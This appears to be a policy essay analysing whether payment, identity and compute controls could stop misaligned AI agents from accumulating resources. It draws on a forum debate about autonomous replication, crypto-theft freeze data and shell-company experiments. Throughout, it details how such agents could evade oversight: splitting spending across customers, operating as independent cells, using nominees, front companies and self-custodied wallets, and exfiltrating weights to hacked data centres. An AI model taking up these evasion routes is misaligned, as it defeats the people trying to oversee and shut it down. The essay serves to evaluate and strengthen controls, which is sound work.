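The Bank of England was also considering limits on stablecoins, partly because British lending depends heavily on bank deposits. It had discussed limiting how much each holder could own but, according to Clifford Chance, was moving towards capping the amount each issuer could issue. A limit on each holder would restrain accumulation more directly, but only if someone could tell which wallets belonged to the same holder. An issuer cap would not stop one agent from holding a large share of the tokens.

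Davidovic and Tourpe's IMF note discusses human approval for large payments, spending limits built into cards, and "kill switches" that would interrupt an agent's transactions. It recommends spreading these switches across the payment system and using gradual responses before a full shutdown, because a central switch could fail or let attackers stop legitimate payments. Human approval can also delay a payment and leave another firm short of cash. The note has no legal force, and its disclaimer says the views are the authors' own.

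### Fraud controls and misaligned agents

Payment firms built most of these systems to prevent fraud and settle disputed purchases. Mastercard lists the risks that led to Verifiable Intent, including agents overspending or buying the wrong product and merchants having to refund unauthorised purchases. In its announcement of the scheme, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026), Mastercard promises a clear audit trail if a customer disputes a payment. Visa presents its protocol as a way to block malicious bots and reduce fraud. An agent that gathers resources for itself while paying every bill on time falls outside these purposes.

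Spending limits would still slow some misaligned agents. Suppose an agent wants $500 a month for its own server. If it can use only the studio's card, which has a $100 limit, it cannot pay. But if it works for 50 customers and can hide $10 a month in each one's bill, it can still collect $500, because each limit covers a single customer. Such limits protect a user's money better than they prevent an agent from accumulating resources. An agent could also avoid a rule requiring approval for large purchases by splitting them, unless the rule also applied to combined spending.

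Monitoring could catch misuse that the limits don't prevent, but agents make monitoring harder. Banks' fraud systems treat rapid, machine-like activity as suspicious, and legitimate agents now behave this way. Participants at the roundtable knew of no satisfactory solution. A bank that relaxes its alerts to let legitimate agents work may also miss an agent that is moving money to its own wallets.

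Refusing unidentified payers could do more, because the seller does not have to notice any wrongdoing. An agent without a mandate or an approved key would fail the check on its first attempt. The roundtable's participants expected merchants to demand some form of certification, like the security standards for firms that handle card data, and thought few regular businesses would deal with agents that lacked it. But merchants would demand certification mainly to avoid losses from fraud, and they risk little when an agent pays in advance with an irreversible stablecoin payment.

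## The view that misaligned agents would go around the controls

If a seller turns away an agent that has no credentials, the agent can search continuously until it finds a seller who doesn't check. Sceptics of identity and payment checks therefore expect them to inconvenience lawful agents and do little to limit misaligned ones.

Much of the dispute goes back to a 2024 exchange on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) warned that too few people were discussing agents that can copy themselves and adapt to obstacles. Segerie thought open-source AI made the threat severe and wanted an international treaty to stop such systems from spreading. Several researchers debated in the comments how hard these agents would be to shut down.

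### Intermediaries and separate cells

Hjalmar Wijk made the most detailed case that misaligned agents would be hard to stop. Wijk works on threat modelling and risk assessment at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He starts with agents that already have money, perhaps from crime. These agents still have to obtain chips, set them up and maintain them (unless a cloud company does this), and avoid the police and anyone else who wants to shut them down.

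Wijk wrote that large numbers of chips were untracked, including gaming graphics cards and data-centre chips, and that many sellers barely checked who their customers were. An agent could also recruit people to buy chips for it or set up front companies. If the United States and its allies started confiscating gaming cards, other countries might keep looser rules, perhaps to attract AI engineers who disliked the new restrictions.

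The agents would then need somewhere to run the chips. Wijk expected them to find hosting companies in many countries that would ask few questions. If governments prevented this, the agents could put small installations in ordinary office buildings, where he thought their electricity use would be very hard to spot.

To survive police action, the agents could work as dozens or hundreds of separate "cells", each with its own security, so that police who found one would not automatically find the others. Wijk compares the cells to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which governments have struggled to eliminate even at great expense. He thinks many of these steps would be hard, but that none requires superhuman ability.

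He argues only that agents of roughly human ability might be difficult to shut down completely, even if the world made a concerted effort. He does not claim that they could get 5 percent of the world's chips or compete with a well-funded company, and he expects their position to worsen as manufacturers and governments handle newer and better chips more carefully. He also does not claim that these skills would be enough for a takeover or significant damage, or that safety researchers should concentrate on this threat. He says people could certainly limit the scale of such agents. Controls on money and compute are meant to do that, so much of his case is compatible with supporting them.

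Wijk wanted developers to test models for these skills, because a model that could not keep itself running in hiding would be unlikely to pose a threat. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, pointed out that a model too weak to survive outside its developer's systems might still cause serious problems with the access it has inside them. Wijk later accepted this correction in *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*. Payment checks and registers have the same gap, because an agent can misuse its developer's chips without buying any.

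### Why paying might be easier to stop than crime

Wijk was answering Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time. In *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*, Ngo asked whether the agents were supposed to get their money from crime and then buy compute legitimately. He thought it would be hard to stop the crime but relatively easy to stop the payments for compute.

It makes sense to treat the two steps differently. Someone committing fraud can try millions of potential victims and needs only a few to make a mistake. A company that rents out servers can check customers before they start and, because it provides a continuing service, can also review their accounts later and end their contracts. Governments can also inspect a few hundred large sellers of compute much more easily than they can protect everyone who has an email address.

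Greenblatt was less sure. He thought locking down legitimate compute would mean stopping people from buying or renting servers with eight H100s, a common data-centre chip, which could be quite difficult. Ordinary companies routinely rent such servers. A seller could easily refuse a customer that presented itself as an unsponsored agent, but an agent with money would more likely send a person or a front company. Ngo's reply therefore works only if sellers find out who is behind a customer, as well as asking for a name. Wijk's view holds only if agents can keep finding people who will lend them a name. Those helpers would charge money and could steal from the agents or talk to the police, so even successful evasion would make compute more expensive.

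### Size and detection

Agents might have far more skilled labour than any criminal organisation has had, because they can start more copies of themselves. Ngo replied that more labour would make the agents easier to detect and shut down.

A thousand copies of an agent that open accounts, look for clients and rent servers leave records with other companies every day. An agent has to do some of this work to earn money or get more compute. Other work, such as planning, writing code and checking each other's output, can be done on one machine and leaves little for anyone else to notice.

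Splitting into cells reduces the damage when someone notices a record, though it does not reduce the number of records. Suppose each dealing with an outsider has a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the group responsible. A single organisation that needs 5,000 dealings has less than a 1 percent chance of completing them all unnoticed, and it loses everything if it is exposed. If 100 independent cells make 50 dealings each, investigators will expose about five of them and the rest will carry on.

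The cells have to be independent for this to work. Copies of the same model may well choose the same hosting company, make the same mistakes and write similar messages, so an investigator who studied one cell could learn how to find the rest. Cells that share money or software also leave evidence connecting them. Wijk recognises the problem and says each cell would need enough labour to work out its own security. Human insurgents already have some of this variety because they are different people.

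Cells also cannot be as small as the agents like if they run a large model. Greenblatt guessed that such a model might take up 5 terabytes even in compressed form, which is too much for one server with eight H100s but might fit on 8 to 12 of them. That raised the question of whether the servers would need the fast, specialised connections that AI companies use. Wijk made a rough calculation for a model of about 10 terabytes that uses a quarter of its 10 trillion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), spread over 20 servers:

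- Each server would do 2 × 10 trillion ÷ (4 × 20) = 250 billion operations per token.
- It would pass about 32 kilobytes per token to the next server, so a connection of 1 gigabyte per second could carry at most about 30,000 tokens per second.
- At half that rate, each server would do 15,000 × 250 billion = 3.75 quadrillion operations per second, about 20 to 25 percent of its capacity.

Wijk concluded that a connection of this speed would probably work, though not obviously. Greenblatt regards it as normal for a data centre. The agents could therefore probably do without specialised networking, a purchase that might have exposed them.

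But such a cell would be large. Its twenty servers would contain 160 chips and, at roughly 10 kilowatts per server, draw about 200 kilowatts, as much as well over 100 American homes use on average. A landlord or electricity company could notice this in a normal office building. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer servers would be enough today, and smaller models can run on a single server or less. The agents would still have to choose between running a weaker model in many inconspicuous places and a stronger one in a few conspicuous places. How much they would lose by choosing the weaker model depends largely on which open-weight models are available.

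### How leaky controls could still make agents shrink

Both sides can be right that some agents would get around the controls and still disagree about whether agents would multiply. The simple calculation below shows what that depends on, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates.

Let r be the revenue that an agent earns in a month from each dollar's worth of compute, at ordinary prices. Let p be the extra share it has to pay because it is avoiding checks, and h the share of its compute that the authorities or sellers take away each month. If the agent spends all its revenue on compute for the next month, its stock is multiplied each month by

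r × (1 − h) ÷ (1 + p)

If an agent earns $130 from $100 of compute, r is 1.30. If evasion makes compute 25 percent more expensive, the $130 buys what an ordinary customer would get for $104. If the authorities then shut down 10 percent of this, $93.60 worth is left. The factor is 0.936, so the agent's stock of compute is shrinking even though its business is profitable and it keeps 90 percent of what it buys.

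With weaker controls that raise the price by only 10 percent and take away 5 percent a month, the factor is about 1.12 and the stock doubles in about six months. The table shows how a stock of $100,000 would change in these and other cases.

| Case | r | p | h | Monthly factor | Stock after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 1.30 | 0 | 0 | 1.30 | $2.3 million |
| Weaker controls | 1.30 | 10% | 5% | 1.12 | $401,000 |
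| Stronger controls | 1.30 | 25% | 10% | 0.936 | $45,000 |
| Stronger controls, agent earns more | 1.50 | 25% | 10% | 1.08 | $252,000 |
| Weaker controls, agent earns less | 1.10 | 10% | 5% | 0.95 | $54,000 |

Imperfect controls are enough if they cost the agent more than its profit margin. Several partial controls can do this together even when none would alone. At r = 1.30, a 25 percent surcharge without seizures would leave a factor of 1.04, and 10 percent seizures without a surcharge would leave 1.17. In the earlier example of an A-corp mandate, the extra 30 percent that sellers demanded to break the law would bring the factor to exactly 1 without any seizures.

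Even controls that fail to stop growth can delay it. An agent with no controls to avoid would need about 18 months to get from $100,000 to $10 million of compute at r = 1.30. Under the weaker controls it would need about 40 months.

However, the result depends heavily on the profit margin. If better models let agents earn $1.50 from each dollar of compute, the stronger controls no longer make them shrink. But competition should reduce what a hidden agent can earn from honest work, because lawful companies can run similar agents without paying the surcharge or losing servers to the police, and so can charge less for the same services. The hidden agent may be left with crimes that lawful companies won't commit.

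The share taken away each month, h, will probably change too. If Ngo is right that larger groups are easier to find, h will rise as the agents grow. With r at 1.30 and p at 10 percent, growth would stop once the authorities were taking about 15 percent a month, though the agents could survive at that size. But if the copies that hide best are the ones that survive, h could fall again, and investigators would have to improve just to keep the agents from growing.

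### One large theft, or compute that costs nothing

The calculation assumes that agents pay for compute out of steady earnings. One large theft would break that assumption. Under the stronger controls, the agent's $100,000 of compute slowly shrinks. If the agent stole enough money to buy $10 million of compute at ordinary prices, the same controls would take almost six years to bring it back to where it started. In that time, it could find ways to earn more or avoid detection better.

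Smaller thefts could keep a shrinking population of agents from disappearing. If the agents added $10,000 of stolen compute every month while their existing stock shrank by 6.4 percent a month, the stock would level off at about $156,000. The controls would limit the agents but never eliminate them. A bank or exchange may therefore achieve more by blocking one unusually large transfer than by stopping many small payments.

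An agent that breaks into other people's computers and runs there does not need to pay for computing, so it avoids the surcharge and every identity check at the point of sale. It can also keep running without earning anything. Its growth then depends on whether it gets into new machines faster than owners remove it. If each captured machine led to another 0.2 a month and owners then recovered 10 percent of the total, the number of captured machines would grow by 8 percent a month. If owners recovered 20 percent, it would shrink by 4 percent a month. Better computer security could raise the recovery rate by that much, which registers and payment checks cannot do.

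Elias Schmied considers such a case in a later post on the forum LessWrong, in which a group of agents copies its weights out of a developer's systems and installs itself in hacked data centres. Schmied thinks finding and deleting every copy would be difficult, because the agents would be good at hacking, and might require large cyber operations and cooperation between governments. He opposes trying, mainly because he sees a good chance that the agents would not be deeply hostile and would only want more compute to help other versions of themselves. That is a reason to be cautious about an all-out hunt, but not really a reason to sell to such agents. Even if the group wanted compute for a fairly harmless purpose, it would still have taken it without permission, and nobody could be sure that its purpose would stay harmless.

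The chips that run the largest models are expensive, and an owner who could be renting them out has a strong reason to notice when an agent is stealing time on them. People pay less attention to old servers and home computers, but these can usually run only smaller models. An agent that uses a small share of many machines might go unnoticed for longer, but it would run more slowly. Large AI companies can also use their own models to look for intruders, and they have far more compute for this than a group in hiding would. It is unclear whether they would protect anyone besides themselves and their customers.

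### Agents far more capable than people

Wijk's case is about agents of roughly human ability. A more pessimistic claim is that no control of this kind would work against an agent far more capable than people. Such an agent could invent products nobody else can make, persuade officials and bank employees to help it, and find flaws in the software that checks identities. It might also run its companies with genuine documents and pay all their taxes.

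A very capable agent would improve all three numbers in the calculation. If it earned $2 from each dollar of compute, paid a 2 percent surcharge to evade the controls and lost 1 percent a month to seizures, its stock would almost double every month. If governments raised the surcharge tenfold to 20 percent and doubled seizures to 2 percent, its stock would still grow by a factor of about 1.6 a month. Such an agent might not bother to evade the controls. It could become rich through a registered company and use the money later, or get what it wanted from people who were happy to give it.

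This claim is hard to dispute for a sufficiently capable agent, but supporters of controls do not need to dispute it. They can answer that such agents will not arrive everywhere at once. Weaker misaligned agents may come first, and controls that would fail against a much more capable agent could still stop the weaker ones from accumulating money, chips and helpers. When the controls catch one, investigators also learn how such agents behave and which companies sold to them.

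The other answer is that the controls delay the agent. In the earlier example, the weaker controls delayed it by almost two years, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development. But the delay is useful only if people use it, for example to improve security or find out how to train models that do not try to get around controls. It is also shorter than it looks if the agent gets better at earning money and hiding in the meantime. An agent that could replace its own model with a newer one would become more capable even if it had little money.

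The claim that highly capable agents would go around these controls is therefore a good reason not to rely on them alone, but it doesn't justify doing without them. A government that believed the controls would hold against any agent might let developers release more dangerous models than it otherwise would, and would then be worse off than with no controls. If it instead treated them as a way to slow down weaker agents, it would lose little more than the effort spent on them if a stronger agent got around them.

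### The facts that would settle it

Wijk and Ngo mostly disagree about facts, and each of these facts changes a number in the calculation.

| Question | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Can agents earn or steal money, and spend it, without anyone checking who they are? | Revenue (r) and the surcharge (p) |
| Can banks, registers and sellers tell a front company from a real one? | The surcharge and the share taken away (h) |
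| Would enough sellers of compute refuse unidentified customers, and in enough countries? | The surcharge |
| How good a model can agents run on hardware that nobody notices? | Revenue and the share taken away |
| When investigators find one cell, does it lead them to the others? | The share taken away |
| Do lawful competitors push down agents' earnings faster than better models raise them? | Revenue |
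| How much compute can agents take without paying, and how soon do the owners get it back? | Whether the calculation applies at all |

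## Whether an agent can earn and keep money without an identity check

Criminals have tried for decades to hide money from banks that check identities. Their record is the closest thing to a test of whether similar checks would stop a misaligned agent from building up savings.

### How much criminal money the authorities take

Governments seize or freeze less than 1 percent of the world's illicit money, according to the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2011). OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, reports a more exact figure from the same research, which is about 0.2 percent of what drug traffickers and other cross-border organised criminals earn. The researchers estimated those earnings at 1.5 percent of world GDP.

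A seizure rate divides what governments took by what criminals earned, and both numbers are weak. In a UN discussion summarised by CND Blog (2023), one speaker said that countries froze or confiscated an average of $12.8 million each in a year, counting only those that report the amount, and asked for "more and better data". The next speaker, who ran UNODC's work on money laundering, still put the rate at less than 1 percent. Estimates of the money laundered each year range from $800 billion to $2 trillion, and U4, an anti-corruption research centre, warns that these are approximations. Using one end of that range instead of the other would change a seizure rate by a factor of 2.5.

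Europol, the European Union's police agency, tried to produce a better estimate in 2016 by asking each member state for its figures. It concluded that the authorities provisionally seized or froze 2.2 percent of criminal proceeds and finally confiscated 1.1 percent. Europol used an estimate by the research institute Transcrime that illicit markets in the EU generate about €110 billion a year, so the two rates correspond to roughly €2.4 billion and €1.2 billion.

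Only 21 of the national offices that recover criminal assets gave figures for seizures, and 15 gave estimates for confiscation. The missing countries make both the seizure and confiscation rates look too low. They may also explain part of the gap between the two rates, which people usually interpret as money that criminals got back in court. The total criminal profits used to calculate the rates are also uncertain. Agence Europe reports a later estimate of €92 billion to €188 billion for the yearly profits of nine criminal markets. Europol's €2.4 billion would be 1.3 to 2.6 percent of that.

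More recent figures are similar. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) quotes a confiscation rate of about 2 percent, and Agence Europe reports that EU ministers cited a rate below 2 percent when they called for wider use of a 2024 directive that allows the seizure of unexplained wealth. These figures may come from the older work rather than new measurements. Still, every estimate is in the low single digits, and the errors would have to be enormous for the true rate to be, say, 30 percent.

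### What a seizure rate leaves out

Suppose 1,000 thieves would each steal $1 million if the money were easy to keep. Controls deter 400 of them. The police seize 2 percent of what the other 600 steal, and those thieves lose 12 percent of the rest laundering it. The official seizure rate is 2 percent, but the thieves keep about $517 million instead of $1 billion.

The rate would also be 2 percent if the controls had deterred nobody, so it cannot show whether they work. Nobody can count the thefts that did not happen, so any figure for deterrence would be little more than a guess.

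Delays and laundering costs are easier to observe, especially for cryptocurrency, because most blockchains publish every transfer. They also matter more for an agent that needs money to grow. In the earlier calculation, an agent earned $1.30 from each dollar of compute. If the authorities seized 2 percent of its income, its stock of compute would grow by 27 percent a month instead of 30. If it also lost 12 percent of its income to laundering costs, growth would fall to about 12 percent.

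### North Korea's thefts

North Korea is under heavy United Nations sanctions, and few banks will knowingly serve it. Experts cited in the Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026) say this is partly why it turned to stealing cryptocurrency to support its economy and pay for nuclear weapons. Controls on banks changed how the state got money but did not stop it from getting a lot.

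North Korea's hackers have stolen about $12.8 billion in 100 incidents since 2017, including $7.4 billion in 2026, according to *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* by TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Five thefts account for $9.1 billion of the total. The totals depend on which thefts an analyst attributes to North Korea. TRM's figures imply $5.4 billion by the end of 2025, while its rival Chainalysis had counted more than $6.7 billion by then, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea Steals Over $2bn in Crypto in 2025*.

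Most of this year's total was taken on the night of 29 October, when attackers stole about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and moved most of it in about 20 minutes. The FBI blames the North Korean group TraderTraitor. North Korea denies involvement, and Binance has used its own funds to replace most of the assets, according to Radar Digital's *Binance restores 95% after US$ 6.3 billion hack* (2026).

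Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), a blog post compiling the analysts' findings, gives a timeline of the response. Tether froze $971 million of its stablecoin 37 minutes after the main transfers, and Circle froze $823 million of its own three minutes later. Two smaller issuers followed about an hour after that. Shortly after midnight, the committee that oversees the Arbitrum network used emergency powers to take about $30 million from the attackers' wallet. Together, they froze about $2.7 billion within four and a half hours, or 42 percent of what the attackers took.

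The attackers kept about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer that could freeze them. That is 240 times the $10 million theft in the earlier example, where an agent could hold out against strong controls for almost six years. A high freeze rate is therefore much less reassuring when the theft is this large.

Victims have got very little back so far. By 23 November, American authorities had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion and were asking a court for ownership of $1.1 billion, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). On 2 December, The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) described the return of $28 million as the first major recovery. But freezing is enough to limit what a thief can accumulate, because the thief cannot spend a frozen token even if the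 victim never gets it back.

### What it cost to get away

The attackers also lost money escaping the freezes. Novaknown, citing Chainalysis, reports that they swapped $325 million of stablecoins for ether worth $285 million, a loss of 12 percent. This is a surcharge (p) of about 14 percent in the earlier calculation, which by itself would not make an agent with a 30 percent profit margin shrink. Across all their trades, the attackers lost about $119 million on bad prices, according to the data firm Bitquery. Half of that went to arbitrage traders and their bots, who did not need to know whose money it was.

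Those prices were for tokens sold within hours, while issuers were searching for them. A thief with more time might get better prices, though less popular tokens might fetch worse ones.

Hiding the rest has been slow. By 22 November the attackers had put $149 million of bitcoin through services that mix many people's coins to obscure who owns which. Another $2.35 billion was still in wallets investigators had linked to the theft, according to figures from the tracing company Elliptic in Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). At that pace the attackers would need more than a year to mix it all. They may speed up, or may be waiting for attention to fade.

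### Which freezes worked

In other cases, the outcome seems to depend on the kind of token and how fast its issuer acts. CryptoSlate's *Did Tether just freeze $72M in USDT* describes a suspected laundering operation in June 2026 in which about 40 percent of the money may have left before the freeze. The Block covers the theft of one person's bitcoin in 2025, and Killchain, a newsletter very critical of Circle, covers a 2026 theft from the trading platform Drift.

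| Case | Form of the money | Amount | Frozen | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected laundering, 2026 | Tether's stablecoin | $120 million | $72 million | 60% | CryptoSlate |
| Binance, 2026 | Stablecoins, ether, bitcoin and others | $6.36 billion | $2.7 billion | 42% | Novaknown |
| Bybit, 2025 | Almost all ether | $1.5 billion | $43 million | 3% | Novaknown |
| One holder, 2025 | Bitcoin | $330 million | $7 million | 2% | The Block |
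| Drift, 2026 | Circle's stablecoin | $232 million | None in six hours | 0% | Killchain |

A stablecoin issuer can freeze funds, but somebody has to order the freeze. After the Bybit theft, Tether acted within hours and Circle allegedly took more than a day, according to DL News' *Circle's slow response to freeze Bybit hack funds fuels 'bad actor' accusations*. The investigator ZachXBT has since listed 15 cases, worth $420 million, in which he says Circle did too little. Circle told CoinDesk that it freezes assets when the law requires it to, with regard for users' rights and privacy.

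Stolen tokens can be gone long before a court rules, but an issuer that freezes tokens on suspicion can ruin an innocent business. CoinDesk quotes a proposal to protect issuers from lawsuits if they had strong reason to believe a transfer was illicit. This would make it easier to freeze money an agent had stolen, but not money it had earned honestly.

Issuers can also freeze idle money. Datawallet Daily's *Tether Freezes $344 Million Across Two Tron Wallets* reports that Tether froze the funds in April after American authorities linked the wallets to sanctions evasion. An agent that saved in stablecoins would run this risk for as long as it held them. Saving in bitcoin would avoid the risk but expose the agent to price changes. Bitcoin fell more than 3 percent after the Binance theft, which could have left an agent short if it had saved just enough for next month's server bill.

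### People the thieves depended on

North Korea's hackers needed other people at almost every stage. Some got into companies by being hired as IT staff, and others tricked people into clicking a link that exposed their wallets, according to Fortune (2025). The Binance theft may have begun with an engineer's hacked laptop, the exchange told reporters (Reuters, *Binance freezes assets after $6.3 bil. heist, crypto industry's biggest*, 2026).

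Afterwards the attackers needed traders to accept the stablecoins. Reiner (2026) reports in *Binance hack*, citing Elliptic's research, that almost all the mixing has run through a single service whose operator refuses to block the stolen coins. If the operator started blocking them or the police intervened, the attackers would have to find another service large enough to hide their money among other people's.

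A state that holds cryptocurrency and wants to import machinery usually needs someone to exchange it for dollars or another ordinary currency, and that person usually has a bank account. An agent would need fewer of these people if its suppliers accepted tokens directly.

### Money in a self-custodied wallet

An agent that earns $2,000 a month in stablecoins by writing small programs could pay $1,500 to a hosting company that accepts the same tokens and keep the other $500 in a self-custodied wallet. After two years it would have saved $12,000 without using a bank or an exchange. If its clients and the hosting company did not ask who it was, it would also have done this without passing an identity check.

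The agent can spend the $12,000 on anything people sell for tokens, including other cryptocurrencies and some software, server time and freelance work. Paying a supplier who wants a bank transfer is harder and puts a human name in the records, because the agent must either open an exchange account with a person's or company's identity or find someone to pay on its behalf.

The hosting company faces the same problem when it spends the tokens it receives. It has to pay for electricity, rent and new chips, mostly in ordinary money, so it probably exchanges many of its tokens at a firm that knows its identity. That firm could ask where the tokens came from, or refuse to serve the company unless it identified its customers. Governments could use such firms to restrict sellers who take anonymous payments, even where they cannot restrict the buyers. This would work less well if the sellers' suppliers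 began to accept tokens, since nobody in the supply chain would then need to convert tokens into ordinary money.

### Limits on these wallets in late 2026

The main rules put duties on firms that deal with self-custodied wallets, but none requires every owner of such a wallet to prove their identity.

Under the FATF standards, an exchange should collect details about the other party when a customer sends tokens to a self-custodied wallet or receives them from one. The duties on firms generally don't cover direct transfers between two such wallets, but the standards call for governments to study the risks of these transfers and permit further measures.

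The European Union is stricter with exchanges. Since the end of 2024, an exchange has had to verify that a customer controls a self-custodied wallet before moving more than €1,000 between it and the customer's account. From July 2027, another regulation will ban exchanges from offering anonymous accounts or accounts for coins designed to conceal transactions. People may still hold tokens in their own wallets and pay one another directly.

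In the United States, financial firms must pass on customers' details with transfers of $3,000 or more. The Treasury proposed in 2020 that they also keep records of larger transfers to self-custodied wallets and report the largest, but the proposal stalled. The GENIUS Act requires issuers to be able to freeze their tokens wherever they are held, including in self-custodied wallets. Killchain suggests that Tether has been cooperating more readily to gain influence before regulators finish the detailed rules.

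The EU's check would stop an agent from withdrawing more than €1,000 from an exchange to a wallet unless its helper could show ownership of the wallet. But a helper with the wallet's secret key could pass the check and then give the agent a copy. None of these rules would affect the agent in the example above until it wanted ordinary money.

A ban on payments from unidentified wallets would close the gap in theory, but it would also affect people who use such wallets lawfully, and a government could enforce it only against sellers it could find. A rule requiring large sellers of compute to refuse such payments would be narrower, and compliance would be easier to check.

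### Where an agent differs from a thief

Almost all the evidence above concerns crime, and an agent may not need to commit any. The Binance thieves lost 42 percent of what they stole because the exchange noticed the theft and issuers knew which tokens to freeze. Seizure rates measure how well the police find the proceeds of crime. A misaligned agent that saves money it earned legally creates no victim and no stolen tokens to trace. Such an agent could probably keep modest sums more easily than thieves can.

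Speed gives an agent only a limited advantage, because ordinary software can already split and move money quickly. Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026) reports that the Binance attackers moved most of what they stole in about 20 minutes. It also reports that Elliptic found they used 12,000 wallets but saw no evidence that AI agents were making the decisions. An agent might still react faster to a freeze in the middle of the night, but it would need buyers for its tokens, and selling a large amount quickly drives the price down.

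Running many copies would help an agent more with earning money than with hiding one large sum. A thousand copies could each take small jobs and keep a few hundred dollars, and no single wallet would attract attention. A criminal organisation of that size would have to pay a thousand members, any of whom might talk to the police. The copies would each need compute, but not salaries.

Police can't arrest an AI agent, and North Korea's hackers are almost as safe from arrest while they stay in North Korea. In both cases, police can still arrest the people who launder the money or lend their names. An agent also doesn't buy houses, cars or jewellery, which often expose human criminals and are easy to confiscate. It would probably spend most of its money on servers, so the hosting company would have the best chance of noticing it.

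A delay in using money hurts an agent more than it hurts a state. North Korea can leave $2.35 billion in watched wallets for a year and still have it, but an agent has to pay for a server the whole time and loses whatever it could have earned with the money. In the earlier calculation, an agent with no controls to avoid turned $100,000 of compute into $2.3 million in a year, so a year-long freeze would cost it most of that growth even if the freeze then failed.

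A delay in using stolen money is less likely to shut the agent down. After three weeks, the Binance attackers had mixed about 6 percent of their bitcoin and other linked holdings. If an agent could use the same share of a stolen $100,000, it would have $6,000, enough to rent a $500-a-month server for a year. It could also store its files cheaply and stop running until the money was safe to use, but it would then depend on a person or another program to restart it.

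## Whether identity checks and company registers expose shell companies

An AI agent with $12,000 in a wallet cannot open a bank account in its own name, but a company can, because it is a legal person. A shell company is a registered company with little or no business of its own. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, reports that one costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars and can be set up online in hours or days. Most shell companies are lawful, and many just hold property for their owners.

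Suppose someone forms a company and lets an agent run it. A cloud provider confirms that the company exists and that its card works. The bank that issued the card also asks for the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls the company. The name it receives may belong to a nominee, someone who lends their name to a company that another person controls. Or the shares may belong to a second company in another country, and the bank then has to find out who owns that one. The company can pass all these checks without anyone disclosing that an agent runs it.

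A nominee director may know almost nothing about what the company does. In December 2009, authorities in Bangkok searched a plane and found North Korean weapons bound for Iran. A New Zealand shell company had leased the plane, and its director on record was Lu Zhang. Findley and colleagues recount in a later book, which shares the report's title, that a court convicted her on 74 counts of giving a false address, then released her because she clearly knew of no other crime.

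### Emails to 3,773 formation firms

People usually buy shell companies from formation firms, which file the paperwork and often supply nominees. The FATF's standards require that the authorities be able to find out who really owns a company. In practice this depends on formation firms asking their customers for identification.

To test identity checks, Findley and colleagues posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms that set up companies. The firms were in 182 countries, and most of the emails were sent in 2010 and 2011. Each consultant claimed to want a company for ordinary-sounding reasons, such as lower taxes, limited liability and confidentiality. Most of the emails asked what the company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed.

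The researchers randomly assigned different versions of the email. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a small, rich country with little corruption, such as Sweden. In the corruption version, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of a country such as Lebanon or Yemen and worked with Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Other versions mentioned the FATF rule, warned of penalties for breaking it, or offered extra money for confidentiality.

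Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a government photo document. This includes the 22 percent that asked for no identification at all. The rest split about evenly between asking for proper identification and refusing the business. One firm had told the researchers in an earlier exchange that "no information is taken, so none can be given".

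The table gives results for the international sample, which included only 63 American firms. Each figure is a share of all emails of that kind, including those that got no answer.

| Version of the email | Firm wanted no identification | Firm wanted certified identification | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| FATF rule mentioned | 9.0% | 16.9% | 48.6% |
| Penalties mentioned | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% |
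| Extra payment offered | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |

The apparent terrorist found it harder than the Swede to get an anonymous company, but the apparently corrupt official found it about as easy, although firms should have checked both risky customers more carefully. Telling firms about the rule made no real difference, so ignorance was probably not the problem. Mentioning the tax authority worked better in a separate American sample, where it cut offers without identification from 11.1 to 7.6 percent.

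Some of the firms that did not reply may have been avoiding a customer who seemed suspicious. To check, the researchers sent them a harmless question about whether they were still in business. More than 90 percent ignored that too, so most of them probably never answer strangers.

### Rich countries did worse than tax havens

Findley and colleagues also calculated the "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer would have to approach to get one offer of a company without showing identification. A higher count means better compliance. The count was 25.2 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 7.8 in rich ones. A later paper by members of the same team gives about 10 for rich countries, still the lowest of the three. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of the experiment, also found that firms in rich countries were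 significantly less compliant than those in developing countries or tax havens.

American firms were among the worst at checking identity. They rarely answered, but 41.5 percent of those that did asked for no identification, compared with 16.5 percent in the international sample. Only 10 of 1,722 asked for certified documents. Since poorer countries did better than rich ones, the cost of enforcing the rules cannot be the main obstacle, and Findley and colleagues blame unwillingness to enforce them. Tax havens had tightened their laws under pressure from those same rich countries.

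These counts are for human shoppers, who may give up after a few emails. If each email has an 8.4 percent chance of success, the average for the international sample, 50 emails have about a 99 percent chance of producing at least one offer. At the tax havens' rate of about 4 percent, the chance is still 87 percent. Tripling the count would therefore hardly slow software that can write to every firm it finds. A country stops such a search only if none of its firms makes an offer. No firm did so in eight of the places that received at least 25 emails, including Jersey, the Cayman Islands and Denmark.

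When the researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, offers without identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent of approaches, requests for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent, and refusals rose (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022, *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*). The two rounds covered different sets of firms, so the small increase in anonymous offers may not reflect a real change, but there was no visible improvement after ten years of new laws.

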